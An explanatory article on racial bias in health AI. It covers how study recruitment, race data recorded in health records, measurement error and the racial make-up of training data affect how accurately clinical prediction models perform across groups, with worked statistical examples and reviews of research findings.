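# Racial Bias in Health AI: How Study Recruitment and Training Data Affect Who the Tools Work For

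## Race categories, recruitment designs and the data behind health AI

Health AI tools are computer programs that use patterns in earlier patients' data to estimate something about a new patient, such as the chance of a heart attack or the outline of an organ on a scan. The earlier patients either joined a research study or received care at a hospital that shared its records. Their racial make-up often differs from that of the tool's target population, the patients on whom doctors will use it. The tool may then be less accurate for some groups than for others, though the size of the gap varies a good deal from case to case.

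An early example is the US National Cancer Institute's Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool, a short statistical formula that many papers call the Gail model. It is based on data primarily from White women, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), yet researchers often used it to decide who could join prevention trials. In *Projecting individualized absolute invasive breast cancer risk in African American women*, Gail and colleagues (2007) built a new formula from Black women's data and applied both formulas to Black women whom one such trial had screened. With the new formula, 30.3% of the women reached the threshold of 1.66% risk over five years, compared with 14.5% with the old one.

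### How developers build and test a prediction model

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate their risk of an outcome. To build one, developers gather a training set of patients whose outcomes they already know, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. A neural network that reads mammograms may have millions of these numbers, but the breast cancer formula has only a handful, so it is easier to see how it was built. Gail and colleagues compared 1,607 Black women who had invasive breast cancer with 1,647 who did not, and estimated how much a woman's age at first period, relatives with breast cancer and earlier benign biopsies each raised or lowered her risk. About half the women in the study had cancer, far more than in any real population, so the researchers also needed national cancer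 and death rates for Black women to calculate a woman's actual risk.

Developers then need a test set of patients who played no part in the fitting. The easiest way to get one is to hold back a random portion of the original data, but those patients come from the same clinics as the training set, so a good result on them is weak evidence about patients elsewhere. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) compares published AI models with human practitioners. In the country or city where the models were built, they averaged 82.9% accuracy and the practitioners 77.3%. Elsewhere the models averaged 74.1%, no better than the practitioners' 76.3%. The tasks differed between the two settings, so the change of location doesn't account for the whole drop, but statisticians expect a drop of this kind under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ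 from its training data, for example in patients' racial make-up.

Two measures of accuracy recur in this literature. The first, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Suppose a model gives two sick patients risks of 30% and 10%, and three healthy patients risks of 20%, 8% and 5%. The sick patient has the higher risk in five of the six possible sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing 0.5. Many medical papers instead report a C-statistic or C-index, which means the same thing for most purposes.

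Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 people, about 20 of them should have the event. If 40 do, the model has underestimated the risk by half, and the ratio of expected to observed cases is 0.5 instead of 1.

A model's calibration can change without any change in how it ranks patients. Halving every risk in the example of five patients changes the calibration but not the ranking or the AUC. The same thing happens with real patients. The pooled cohort equations are a standard American formula for ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. In a large Southern California health system, they overestimated risk by 68% in White women and by 125% in Black men, according to *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment*. Recalibration, which rescales the predictions, brought the average close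 to the observed rate in most groups but didn't change the C-index. A model can also be right about a group's average risk but poor at picking out which members will fall ill. The new breast cancer formula for Black women predicted roughly the right number of cancers in an independent study, but it ranked individual women less well than the older tool did.

### Race, ethnicity, ancestry and skin tone

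"Race" in this field covers several things that a model may respond to separately. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) treats race as a sociopolitical construct that has served to justify a social hierarchy and has no genetic basis. Scientists still disagree over whether this makes race biologically meaningless for research. Ethnicity usually refers to shared culture, language or origin, although US federal forms long offered only two options, "Hispanic or Latino" and "Not Hispanic or Latino". Genetic ancestry describes a person's lines of descent, which geneticists infer from DNA. Skin tone is a physical property that instruments can measure, and it varies widely among people who choose the same racial category.

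Whether ancestry or skin tone matters more depends on the tool's inputs. Ancestry matters most for a polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many DNA variants. *Addition of polygenic risk score to a risk calculator* recounts that researchers first developed such scores for breast cancer in people of European ancestry and only later developed a separate one for women of African ancestry. Skin tone matters for anything that depends on light passing through or reflecting off skin, including photographs of moles and the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen.

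A tool that reads doctors' notes can pick up how staff write about patients, even though it has no access to DNA or pigment. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* summarises a study by Sun and colleagues, in which the odds that staff had described a patient negatively somewhere in the notes were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. The relevant variable here is race as a social category, so a genetic measure would be the wrong one to balance or adjust for. For a camera-based tool, a dataset with the right mix of racial labels can still have the wrong mix of skin tones.

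The labels also change over time. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the categories for federal statistics, lists seven in *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African. The 2024 revision added the last category and merged the separate race and ethnicity questions into one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). Few agencies will adopt the scheme soon. They have until March 2027 just to submit their plans (OMB, 2026), and in December 2025 a Trump administration official signalled that the government might roll the categories back, the radio station WHQR (2025) reported.

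The Trump administration has proposed that the census stop asking about race, as Wang (2026) reports in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*. Developers need population figures to check whether their data resemble a population, and most of those figures come from the census. The census also provides the denominators for disease rates by race, a point that Grossi (2026) attributes to the sociologist Paul Starr in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*.

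### How race gets into the record, and how often the record is wrong

Participants in research studies normally report their own race. Hospitals collect this information less consistently. Some patients fill in a form before the visit, while others answer a clerk, who types in the reply. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) recounts how researchers have repeatedly found clerks skipping the question and guessing from the patient's face or surname. Staff find the question awkward, and in one survey 28% of patients said they were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race.

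Combining data from different hospitals introduces further errors. Tsalidis and colleagues describe this from their own work on CHoRUS, an NIH project that is assembling the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients for AI research. Some of its hospitals offered over 100 subcategories of ethnicity. Some had a single "multiracial" box, while others let patients tick every race that applied, so the same person could be labeled differently at two hospitals.

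The error rates that Tsalidis and colleagues collect are high. In a survey at two New York City clinics, 33% of respondents at one and 22% at the other identified themselves differently from the clinic's database. In *Challenges With Quality of Race and Ethnicity Data in Observational Databases*, Polubriaginof, Ryan and colleagues (2019) found that 57.9% of the 2.5 million patients in a New York City health system had no race or ethnicity on file. Among patients who recorded their own, 66.5% chose categories that differed from the file. Neither result is a good guide to the country as a whole. The clinic survey was small and dates from 2003, and the health system had far more blanks than the two large US databases in the 2019 study, where about a quarter of records were uninformative. Children's records may be no better. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric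 Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) found that the recorded race exactly matched the parents' answer in 41% to 78% of cases across three systems.

The best national estimate of missing and mismatched race data comes from Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026). *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* linked the primary care records of 5.86 million Americans to their census and survey answers. The health record lacked race for 19.3% of them. Where both sources had an entry, the two disagreed for 8.0%. Race was missing for 17.7% of White patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, which makes the patient population look Whiter than it is. Many mismatches seem to come from the design of forms. Of the patients with one race in the health record and several in the census, 86% attended large practices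 with no multiracial patients on file, presumably because the form had no way to enter more than one race.

Ouyang and colleagues do not call the census answer the correct one. Even between two Census Bureau questionnaires answered within a few years of each other, the recorded race differed for 5.1% of people, partly because one household member often answers for everyone and partly because people change how they identify.

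Errors of this size can hide a real difference between groups. When patients were grouped by the race in their health records, type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common in Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients than in White patients. With the census labels, the gap was 5.5 points. Many of the patients whom clinics had listed as Pacific Islander were recorded differently in the census, and their lower diabetes rate had reduced the group's average. The same mixing of groups will distort the results when a developer uses health-record labels to check a model's accuracy for each group, especially the smallest ones.

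### Four ways to recruit participants

Race-specific recruitment means enrolling participants by racial group, either one group only or fixed numbers from each. Most older studies had no such plan. The Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948, followed residents of one Massachusetts town because investigators wanted a settled community they could re-examine for decades. Nearly all of the residents were White. The NIH did not require the trials it sponsored to include minorities until 1994. A study like Framingham can estimate very well how blood pressure or smoking relates to heart disease among the people it enrolled, but it has too few members of other groups to show whether the same relationships hold for them. The average risk it measures is also specific to one place and period.

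The resulting score can mispredict risk when doctors use it elsewhere. *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease*, a London study of three ethnic groups, found that the Framingham score predicted only 43% of the observed risk in South Asian women. It also predicted only 73% of the risk in European women, so something besides race differed between Massachusetts and London. Training a tool on White patients does not always lead to a racial gap in performance. Noseworthy and colleagues, in work that *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion* also covers, trained a neural network on non-Hispanic White patients to detect a weakly pumping heart, and found that it performed consistently across racial groups in a separate test set. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Training Data Tell Us a Lot* (2025), a summary from the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, that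 health AI cannot be expected to work well for people whom the training data grossly under-represent. The claim is a sensible warning about a tool nobody has tested yet, but it is too strong as a prediction.

Other investigators have enrolled only one group. The Jackson Heart Study follows African American adults in and around Jackson, Mississippi, and the Black Women's Health Study has sent questionnaires to 59,000 Black women across the United States every two years since 1995. Boston University, which helps run the women's study, explains that earlier breast cancer studies had enrolled so few Black women that researchers could hardly build or test a model for them. Enrolling a whole cohort from one group gives investigators enough cases to study which of its members face higher risk. Palmer, Zirpoli and colleagues (2021), in *A Validated Risk Prediction Model for Breast Cancer in US Black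 Women*, fitted a model to data from three earlier studies of Black women and tested it on 51,798 members of the cohort, of whom 1,515 developed invasive breast cancer. The ratio of expected to observed cases was 1.01, which is nearly perfect calibration. The C-statistic was only 0.58, but the usual questionnaire-based models do about as well in White women.

A cohort drawn from a single racial group cannot support comparisons between groups. If developers merge it with a mostly White cohort to make such comparisons possible, the studies will have used different questions, collected data in different years and recruited participants in different ways. All of these differences will be correlated with race in the merged data, and a flexible model cannot separate their effects from those of race. People of the same race may also differ in other ways, so a sample from around one Mississippi city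 may be a poor guide to Black patients in Chicago.

Equal quotas and matched pairs suit studies that mainly aim to measure the difference between groups. When two groups vary to a similar degree, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages is proportional to the square root of 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each. With 1,000 participants, a split of 900 to 100 therefore leaves an uncertainty about 1.7 times as large as a split of 500 to 500. Matching pairs each member of one group with a similar member of the other, so that a factor such as age cannot explain the result. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* applies matching to existing scans. The researchers trained models on various mixtures of Black and White patients and tested each one on 32 matched pairs. That many pairs can reveal a large gap but might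 easily miss a modest one.

Equal quotas distort the overall rate of disease. In a population that is 90% group A, where 5% have a condition, and 10% group B, where 15% do, the overall rate is 6%. A study that enrols equal numbers from each group will find 10%, and a model that has no input related to group will learn that figure and apply it to everyone, which is too high for A and too low for B. Matching has a subtler drawback. If patients in one group typically reach hospital later and sicker, the matched pairs will leave out that difference, even though it will be present among the patients the model is used on.

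Oversampling is a compromise in which investigators enrol more people from smaller groups than their share of the population would give, without making the groups equal in size. The Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) recruited White, Black, Hispanic and Chinese American adults this way to study heart disease in all four groups, and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* describes more than ten years of follow-up. The design gives usable estimates for each group, but analysts who want a figure for the whole population have to apply weights so that each member of an oversampled group counts for less. In the example above, weights would bring the 10% back to 6%. A developer who uses such data without the weights gets the same distortion that equal quotas produce.

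Weighting cannot make up for people a study never enrolled. MESA enrolled only people without cardiovascular disease, so its data are a poor basis for a tool meant for heart patients, whatever the racial mix. Chinese American participants also cannot represent everyone classified as Asian on US forms. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (2026) found that in Singapore, the version of the pooled cohort equations for White Americans overestimated risk among Chinese and Malay people but did not consistently overestimate or underestimate it among Indians. The London study, which tested a different score, found that it greatly underestimated risk for South Asian women. An average result for "Asian" patients could therefore look acceptable even if the risk estimates were wrong for most of them.

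Readers of a published model often cannot tell which of these designs produced its training data. Otokiti, Shih and Williams (2025), in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, reviewed 390 studies of clinical AI and found that 84% did not report the racial composition of their training data. Among the American studies, 44% did not report it.

### Bias from enrolment and bias from measurement or care

Recruitment determines who is in a dataset, but errors can also come from how devices and clinicians measured those people and from the care they received. Enrolling ten times as many Black patients from the same hospitals, by the same methods, would reduce errors caused by small numbers but not those caused by faulty measurement.

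*Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* examines a health system where transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a disease in which a misfolded protein stiffens the heart, was about five times as common among Black patients as among everyone else. Yet across the United States, Black patients bear a disproportionate share of missed and late diagnoses. A patient whose diagnosis is missed is recorded in the training data as healthy. Enrolling more patients from the same clinics adds more of these errors and trains the model more strongly to treat those patients' symptoms as harmless. Researchers call this label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. Missed diagnoses create a risk of this bias, but the researchers judged that the models they tested posed a low risk of harm from algorithmic bias in that health system.

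Pulse oximeters are less accurate in Black patients, which *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (2025) attributes largely to development on data from mostly White patients. This is an enrolment problem for the manufacturer, but a hospital that later trains an AI model on oximeter readings has a measurement problem that even perfectly balanced enrolment would not remove.

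Breast cancer shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of under-representation in research from those of unequal access to care. Black women were under-represented in the trials that preceded the Gail model, and they also had less access to routine screening, as *Social factors matter in cancer risk and survivorship* points out. The model counts earlier biopsies, and a woman who has never had a mammogram is unlikely to have had a biopsy, so a count of zero can mean that her breasts are healthy or that she was never screened. When Gail and colleagues rebuilt the model entirely on Black women's data, its predictions for Black women as a whole came close to the observed number of cancers, but it still underestimated the risk for those who had had biopsies. Unequal screening may be the reason, but their results do not establish this.

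## How the racial make-up of a training sample affects what a model learns

Racial mix affects a model through the fitting procedure, which normally gives every patient in the training set equal weight. The procedure looks for the internal numbers that make the average loss as small as possible. Loss is a penalty that grows with the gap between a patient's prediction and their recorded outcome, for example the square of the difference. With two groups, A and B, the average splits into two parts:

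average loss = (group share of A × average loss in A) + (group share of B × average loss in B)

In *Representation Matters* (2021), Rolf, Worledge and colleagues apply the same formula to the target population, weighting each group by its share of the patients. The formula works for any number of groups.

A small group has little influence because each group's loss is weighted by its share of the data. Suppose A makes up 90% of the data and B 10%, and some change to the model would lower the average loss in A by 0.01 but raise it in B by 0.08. The overall loss would fall by 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 because of A and rise by 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 because of B. That is a net fall of 0.001, so training favors the change. With equal shares, the overall loss would fall by 0.005 and rise by 0.04, a net rise of 0.035, so training would not favor it. Developers can also increase B's influence by giving each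 patient in B more weight, although the model then depends heavily on a few people.

If one model is the best available for both groups, the procedure will find it at almost any group share, given enough data. A conflict between the groups also disappears if the model can tell who belongs to which, because it can then apply a different rule to each. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, express this for medical images:

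risk given the image = sum over groups of (risk given the image and the group × probability of the group given the image)

If the image reveals a patient's group, the probability is close to 1 for that group and 0 for the others, and the model can use the group's own rule. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the probabilities are just the group shares, and the model applies the same compromise to everyone. Jones and Glocker trained networks to distinguish White from non-White patients by their chest X-rays and reached AUCs of 0.94 and 0.95 on two datasets. Identifying sex from photographs of the back of the eye was much harder, with an AUC of 0.64. A model that isn't given patients' race can therefore still treat White and non-White patients differently on some kinds of image.

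### Three differences between groups

Groups can differ in their patients' characteristics, in how common the outcome is, and in how the predictors relate to the outcome. All three differences appear in *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk* (Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues, 2021), which analysed the English health records of 1.47 million adults without diabetes, 90.6% of them White. South Asian patients were on average nine years younger than White patients (36.6 against 45.7) and had a slightly lower body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Over a median follow-up of 6.5 years, doctors diagnosed type 2 diabetes in 6.7% of White patients, 7.4% of South Asian patients and 2.9% of Chinese patients.

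The relationship between BMI and diabetes differed too. South Asian patients with a BMI of 23.9 and Black patients with a BMI of 28.1 had the same diabetes risk as White patients of the same age and sex with a BMI of 30, the usual threshold for obesity. Adjusting for smoking and neighbourhood deprivation made little difference. A model that learned the risk at each BMI mainly from White patients would underestimate the risk for South Asian patients, unless other inputs corrected for this.

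Statisticians call a difference in patient characteristics between groups covariate shift. For example, a minority group may be younger than the majority. If age affects risk in the same way in both groups, a model trained on few young people will make imprecise predictions for the young. Recruiting more young people from either group would improve those predictions equally, so the remedy need not involve race.

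A model can account for label shift, a difference between groups in how common the outcome is, only if some input marks the group. Without one, more data from B only moves the pooled model's overall rate toward B's and away from A's, as equal quotas do. With one, the model needs comparatively few people to learn B's overall level of risk. Label shift can also distort comparisons of accuracy. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) attributes the observed difference in the accuracy of APACHE IV, a score that predicts death in intensive care, between African American patients and others entirely to their different death rates. When the comparison assumed equal death rates, the score performed consistently worse for African American patients.

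A pooled model has the most difficulty when predictors relate to the outcome differently across racial groups. More data from one group will show how the predictors work in that group, but a model that cannot tell the groups apart still has to compromise between them. The relationship may also differ because of how clinics collect the data. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States. White participants who reported a family history of the disease had 1.74 times the odds of developing it within ten years as White participants who did not. For Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98, so reported family history was almost useless for predicting their risk. A race-blind pooled model, which had more inputs, put the odds ratio at 1.26 for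 everyone. It predicted too little risk for Black participants and too much for White participants.

Black participants made up 69% of that cohort, so underrepresentation can't explain the result. Zink and colleagues think a major reason is that family history is less reliably known and recorded for Black patients. The result held after they adjusted for income, education and insurance, but they had no independent record of the relatives' illnesses. If they are right, enrolling more Black participants would give a more precise estimate of the weak relationship but wouldn't make family history a better predictor.

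A drop in accuracy alone does not show which difference between two groups caused it. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) tests a method for identifying the cause, using comparisons that did not involve race. A model that predicted hospital readmission did worse on heart failure patients than on general patients, mainly because the two groups had different characteristics. A model that predicted insurance coverage did worse when moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, mainly because the predictors, especially income, were related to coverage differently there.

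Missed diagnoses can cause label bias, the error in recorded outcomes described in the previous section. Jones and Glocker created this bias on purpose by relabelling 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, then tested the models on correct labels. When a model could not easily distinguish the groups, its accuracy did not fall significantly, because it learned the correct rule from the other group's patients. When it could, as with chest X-rays, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group. Fitting each group separately helps when the groups really differ, but it also lets a model learn one group's labelling errors.

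### A worked example with two groups

*Bias-inducing geometries* (2022) analyses a mathematical model of two groups in which each group's share of the data, its spread, the frequency of the outcome and the rule linking predictors to outcome can vary separately. A simpler calculation, in which only the rule differs between the groups, is enough to show the drawback of pooling their data.

Suppose a single predictor, such as a blood measurement, has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both group A and group B. Each unit of the predictor raises the outcome by 0.4 in group A and by 0.1 in group B. Everything else that affects the outcome is random noise with a variance of 1. The model fits one straight line to everybody by least squares, has no input for group, and has so much data that sampling error is negligible.

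The pooled slope is then the average of the two slopes, weighted by group share. With B at 10%, it is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37. Each group's added squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is the squared difference between the pooled slope and the group's own. This is (0.37 − 0.1)² = 0.0729 for B and (0.37 − 0.4)² = 0.0009 for A, so it is 81 times as large for B as for A. The last column below gives the average added error for a target population that is 90% A and 10% B.

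| Group share of B | Pooled slope | Added error in A | Added error in B | Average in the target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.0009 | 0.0729 | 0.0081 |
| 25% | 0.325 | 0.0056 | 0.0506 | 0.0101 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.0729 | 0.0009 | 0.0657 |

Equal shares give both groups the same added error, but they raise the average added error in this population from 0.0081 to 0.0225, so a developer who looks only at the average will prefer the 10% share for B. Even with equal shares, the pooled model does worse for B than a model that ignored the predictor and gave everyone in B the same prediction, which would have an added error of only 0.1² = 0.01. B has to make up two-thirds of the data before the pooled model does as well.

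None of this would change the AUC for B, because every positive slope ranks the members of B in the same order. Only calibration suffers, because the predictions for B are too high at high values of the predictor and too low at low values. With several predictors, the ranking could also get worse.

A model fitted to B alone avoids the compromise, but it is fitted to fewer people. In a linear model with p predictors and n people, chance error in the estimated slopes adds about p/n to the squared error when the noise variance is 1. Suppose the pooled dataset has ten times as many people as B. If B has n people, the added error is p/n for the B-only model and p/(10n) + 0.0729 for the pooled model, where 0.0729 comes from the compromise. The two are equal when n is about 12.3 × p, so the B-only model becomes more accurate than the pooled one at about 12 people with one predictor and about 600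 with 50 predictors.

The second figure assumes that the 50 predictors are uncorrelated and that the mismatch between the groups still adds 0.0729 in total, as it would if only one slope differed. The p/n rule is also slightly optimistic for samples this small. A more exact version for normally distributed predictors, p/(n − p − 1), moves the crossover points to about 15 and 670. In a real study, the outcome is often yes or no, the predictors are correlated and the noise differs between groups, so neither figure is suitable for planning recruitment.

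The crossover depends even more on how far apart the groups are. If B's slope were 0.3 instead of 0.1, pooling would add only 0.0081 to B's error, and the B-only model would need about 110 people per predictor to beat the pooled model, or more than 5,500 people for 50 predictors. *Data enriched linear regression* (2013) reports a similar trade-off for the simpler problem of estimating an average from a small sample and a larger one from a somewhat different source. Using the larger sample helped when the mismatch was small, but the small sample did best on its own when the mismatch was large. The paper's simulations of regression, the kind of model used here, gave different results, so the findings for averages illustrate the trade-off but don't confirm these figures.

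### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, gave an early general account of these trade-offs. They split the error in each group into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible predictions from the available inputs. Bias and variance describe what happens when the same kind of model is fitted to many training samples of the same size. Bias, a technical term unrelated to prejudice here, is the gap between the typical model from these samples and the best possible one. Variance comes from the scatter of the individual models around the typical one. For the pooled model on group B in the worked example, the noise is 1, the bias is 0.0729 and the variance is about p/(10n). The three parts add up to the total for squared error, but the formula needs extra multipliers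 for yes-or-no predictions.

Enrolling more people from a group reduces variance. A more flexible model, or one that can distinguish the groups, reduces bias. Increasing B's share of the training sample also reduces B's bias in a pooled model, but as the table shows, the model then performs worse for A.

Only new information can reduce noise. If the noise variance in the worked example were 1 in A and 1.5 in B, a model with both slopes exactly right would still have 50% more error in B than in A. Chen and colleagues prove that in such a case a model can have equal average error in both groups only if it has additional inputs or its predictions are worse than the best possible. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) makes a related argument about medical images. If a disease looks different in different groups, it may not be equally predictable in all of them, so an accuracy gap alone is weak evidence of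 a flawed algorithm.

Chen and colleagues tested their approach on intensive care notes from 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital. Of these patients, 70.8% were White, 8.8% Black, 3.4% Hispanic and 2.2% Asian, and the hospital listed the rest as "Other". The model used word counts from the notes written in a patient's first 48 hours to predict death in hospital, with an overall AUC of 0.81.

Hispanic patients had the lowest error and the "Other" group the highest. Group share therefore didn't determine accuracy; if it had, White patients, the largest group, would have had the lowest error. Death rates don't explain the gap between Black and Hispanic patients either, since the two groups died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but had very different error rates. Small groups tend to produce extreme results by chance, and fewer than 900 of the patients were Hispanic, but the differences across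 the five groups as a whole were too large to be explained by chance.

The researchers then trained the model on larger and larger samples. Some gaps between groups narrowed, as would be expected if variance had caused them. Other gaps were concentrated among patients with particular illnesses. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% depending on the group. Chen and colleagues suggest collecting more inputs or more cases for such patients, but did not test whether either would close the gap.

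### A scaling law for group share

To estimate what more data would achieve, Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's error, in which the error falls quickly at first and then levels off. Rolf and colleagues extended this to separate the effect of a group's own data from that of everybody's data:

error in group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The exponents p and q set how fast the error falls as data is added (p is not the number of predictors here). The first term is the error that only more data from the group can reduce, the second is the error that more data from anyone can reduce, and δ is the error that no amount of data removes. The constants σ, τ and δ can differ between groups.

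Rolf and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the predictors work identically in both groups but one group has a higher overall level of the outcome. Data from both groups help estimate the slopes, which relate the predictors to the outcome. Only data from the group itself can be used to estimate its overall level, which adds an error proportional to 1/n_g, where n_g is the number of people from that group in the training sample. A few hundred people from a small group could therefore be enough if the group differs only in its overall level of risk.

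For a dataset of fixed size, the law also gives the share of the data each group should supply to minimize the average error in the target population. That share is proportional to (the group's share of the population × σ²)^(1/(p+1)). If σ is the same for both groups and p is 1, a group that makes up 10% of patients should supply 25% of the data, because the first few members of a small group improve the model more than another member of a large one.

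In the worked example, by contrast, a 10% share gave the lowest average. That calculation assumed unlimited data and a single line for everyone, so adding people from B could only move the line away from A. The scaling law assumes that data from one group never make the model less accurate for another. Real datasets can have too little data and also groups whose patterns conflict, and the best share depends on which problem is worse.

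The paper's only medical dataset was a collection of skin lesion photographs, which the researchers divided by patient age at 55, and none of its experiments varied race. Accuracy over all patients fell sharply when the older group supplied less than about 20% of the images. Between the extremes of the age mix, overall accuracy was fairly flat, but accuracy within each age group changed a good deal. For older patients, error fell as the number of images from their own age group grew, with an estimated exponent of 0.20, and images of younger people contributed almost nothing. At that rate, halving the model's error (measured as 1 − AUC) for older patients would take 32 times as many images of them.

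Rolf and colleagues warn against relying on individual estimates like this one, because quite different constants can fit the same data. They tested the law as a planning tool on book reviews, using pilot samples of 5,000 to choose the mix for a new dataset. When the new dataset was eight times as large as the pilot, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilots.

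They also found a case where more data made the model worse. One of the several studies that supplied the skin images contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on patients from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. The scaling law cannot account for this result, because in its formula more data can only reduce the error.

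### When group share matters for a pre-trained model

Developers of medical AI now often start with a pre-trained model, one that has already learned from a large dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. In *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) investigated when each group's share of the fine-tuning data matters. They pre-trained models on random samples of four datasets: chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and handwritten digits. For each way of dividing a dataset into two groups, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

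They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share increased, and averaged the slopes of the two groups. A slope of 0.1 means that a group's accuracy is about 10 percentage points higher when all of the fine-tuning data come from that group than when none do. These are some of the results from fine-tuning the whole network:

| Dataset and task | How the data were divided | Accuracy slope |
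|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: fluid around the lungs | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 |
| | Age under or over 60 | 0.009 |
| | Male or female | 0.004 |
| | White or non-White | −0.003 |
| | At random | 0.000 |
| Skin photographs: malignant lesions | Source of the images | 0.129 |
| | Central or outer parts of the body | 0.082 |
| | Male or female | 0.058 |
| | Age under or over 50 | 0.049 |
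| | At random | −0.010 |

The slopes range from about zero to 0.13. The random divisions should have a true slope of zero, so their measured slopes show roughly how large the noise is. In the much smaller skin dataset, noise alone produced a slope of −0.010, so an effect of that size there would mean little.

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some groups benefit from a larger share of the training sample: they were scarce in the pre-training data, the pre-trained model performed poorly on them, or the outcome was especially rare or common among them. None held up across all the datasets. Scarcity in pre-training had no statistically significant relationship with how much a group benefited in any of the three real-world datasets. Poor initial performance may be part of the explanation, since it was related to the benefit in the X-rays and the online comments,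 though not in the skin photographs. Outcome imbalance was related to the benefit only in the comments.

Their explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, concerns the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before its final layer turns them into a prediction. For the X-ray network, the list has 1,024 numbers. Under this hypothesis, a group's share of the training sample matters when the two groups' representations lie far apart, because what the final layer learns from one group then doesn't carry over to the other. When the representations overlap, the final layer learns the same thing from patients in either group.

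The simplest example uses handwritten digits. Researchers coloured some digits red and others green, and the network's task was to tell odd numbers from even ones. The task did not require the network to represent colour, and accuracy on red digits was about the same whatever their share. The network did need to represent which digit it was given, and accuracy on digits below 5 fell sharply when they became scarce in the fine-tuning data.

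Alloula and colleagues measured separation using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They compared only patients with the same diagnosis, so that a difference in disease rates would not count as separation. Groups that were further apart generally had steeper slopes. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch. A correlation of 0.33 is weak, and each dataset supplied only five to ten ways of dividing the data.

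They also added a penalty during pre-training that pushed the groups' representations closer together. In the X-ray data, this reduced the distance by about 13%, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero. An intervention like this is better evidence of cause than a correlation. However, the penalty also lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a generally worse model might respond less to its training data for other reasons.

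The mathematical result behind the hypothesis is narrower. It applies to two models that share the same fixed representation and differ only in a final layer, which developers fine-tuned on data with different proportions of each group. Let ε be the total variation distance between the groups among patients with the same diagnosis. For each model, the proportion of sick patients classified correctly in one group can differ from the proportion among all sick patients by at most ε, and the same is true for healthy patients. Because this limit applies to both models, a group's accuracy can change between them by at most 2ε plus any change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 0.002, the group's accuracy can change by at most 0.102, or about 10 percentage points.

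This is only a loose upper limit, so a large distance does not prove that group share will matter. Most of the calculated limits were between 0 and 0.25, whereas the largest accuracy slope the researchers observed when fine-tuning only the last layer was 0.020. In the skin dataset, the limits exceeded 0.5 even for random groups, probably because there were too few images to measure the distance well. The proof also assumes that the representation stays fixed, which is true of last-layer fine-tuning but not of retraining the whole network. The support for full retraining comes from experiments, in which the distances happened to change little.

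The slope for White and non-White patients was close to zero, at −0.003 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole X-ray network and −0.002 when they fine-tuned only the last layer, with a standard deviation of 0.002 in both cases. They repeated the experiment with two large models, each pre-trained on more than a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by race again had little effect, while balancing it by scanner type or by view raised the groups' average accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

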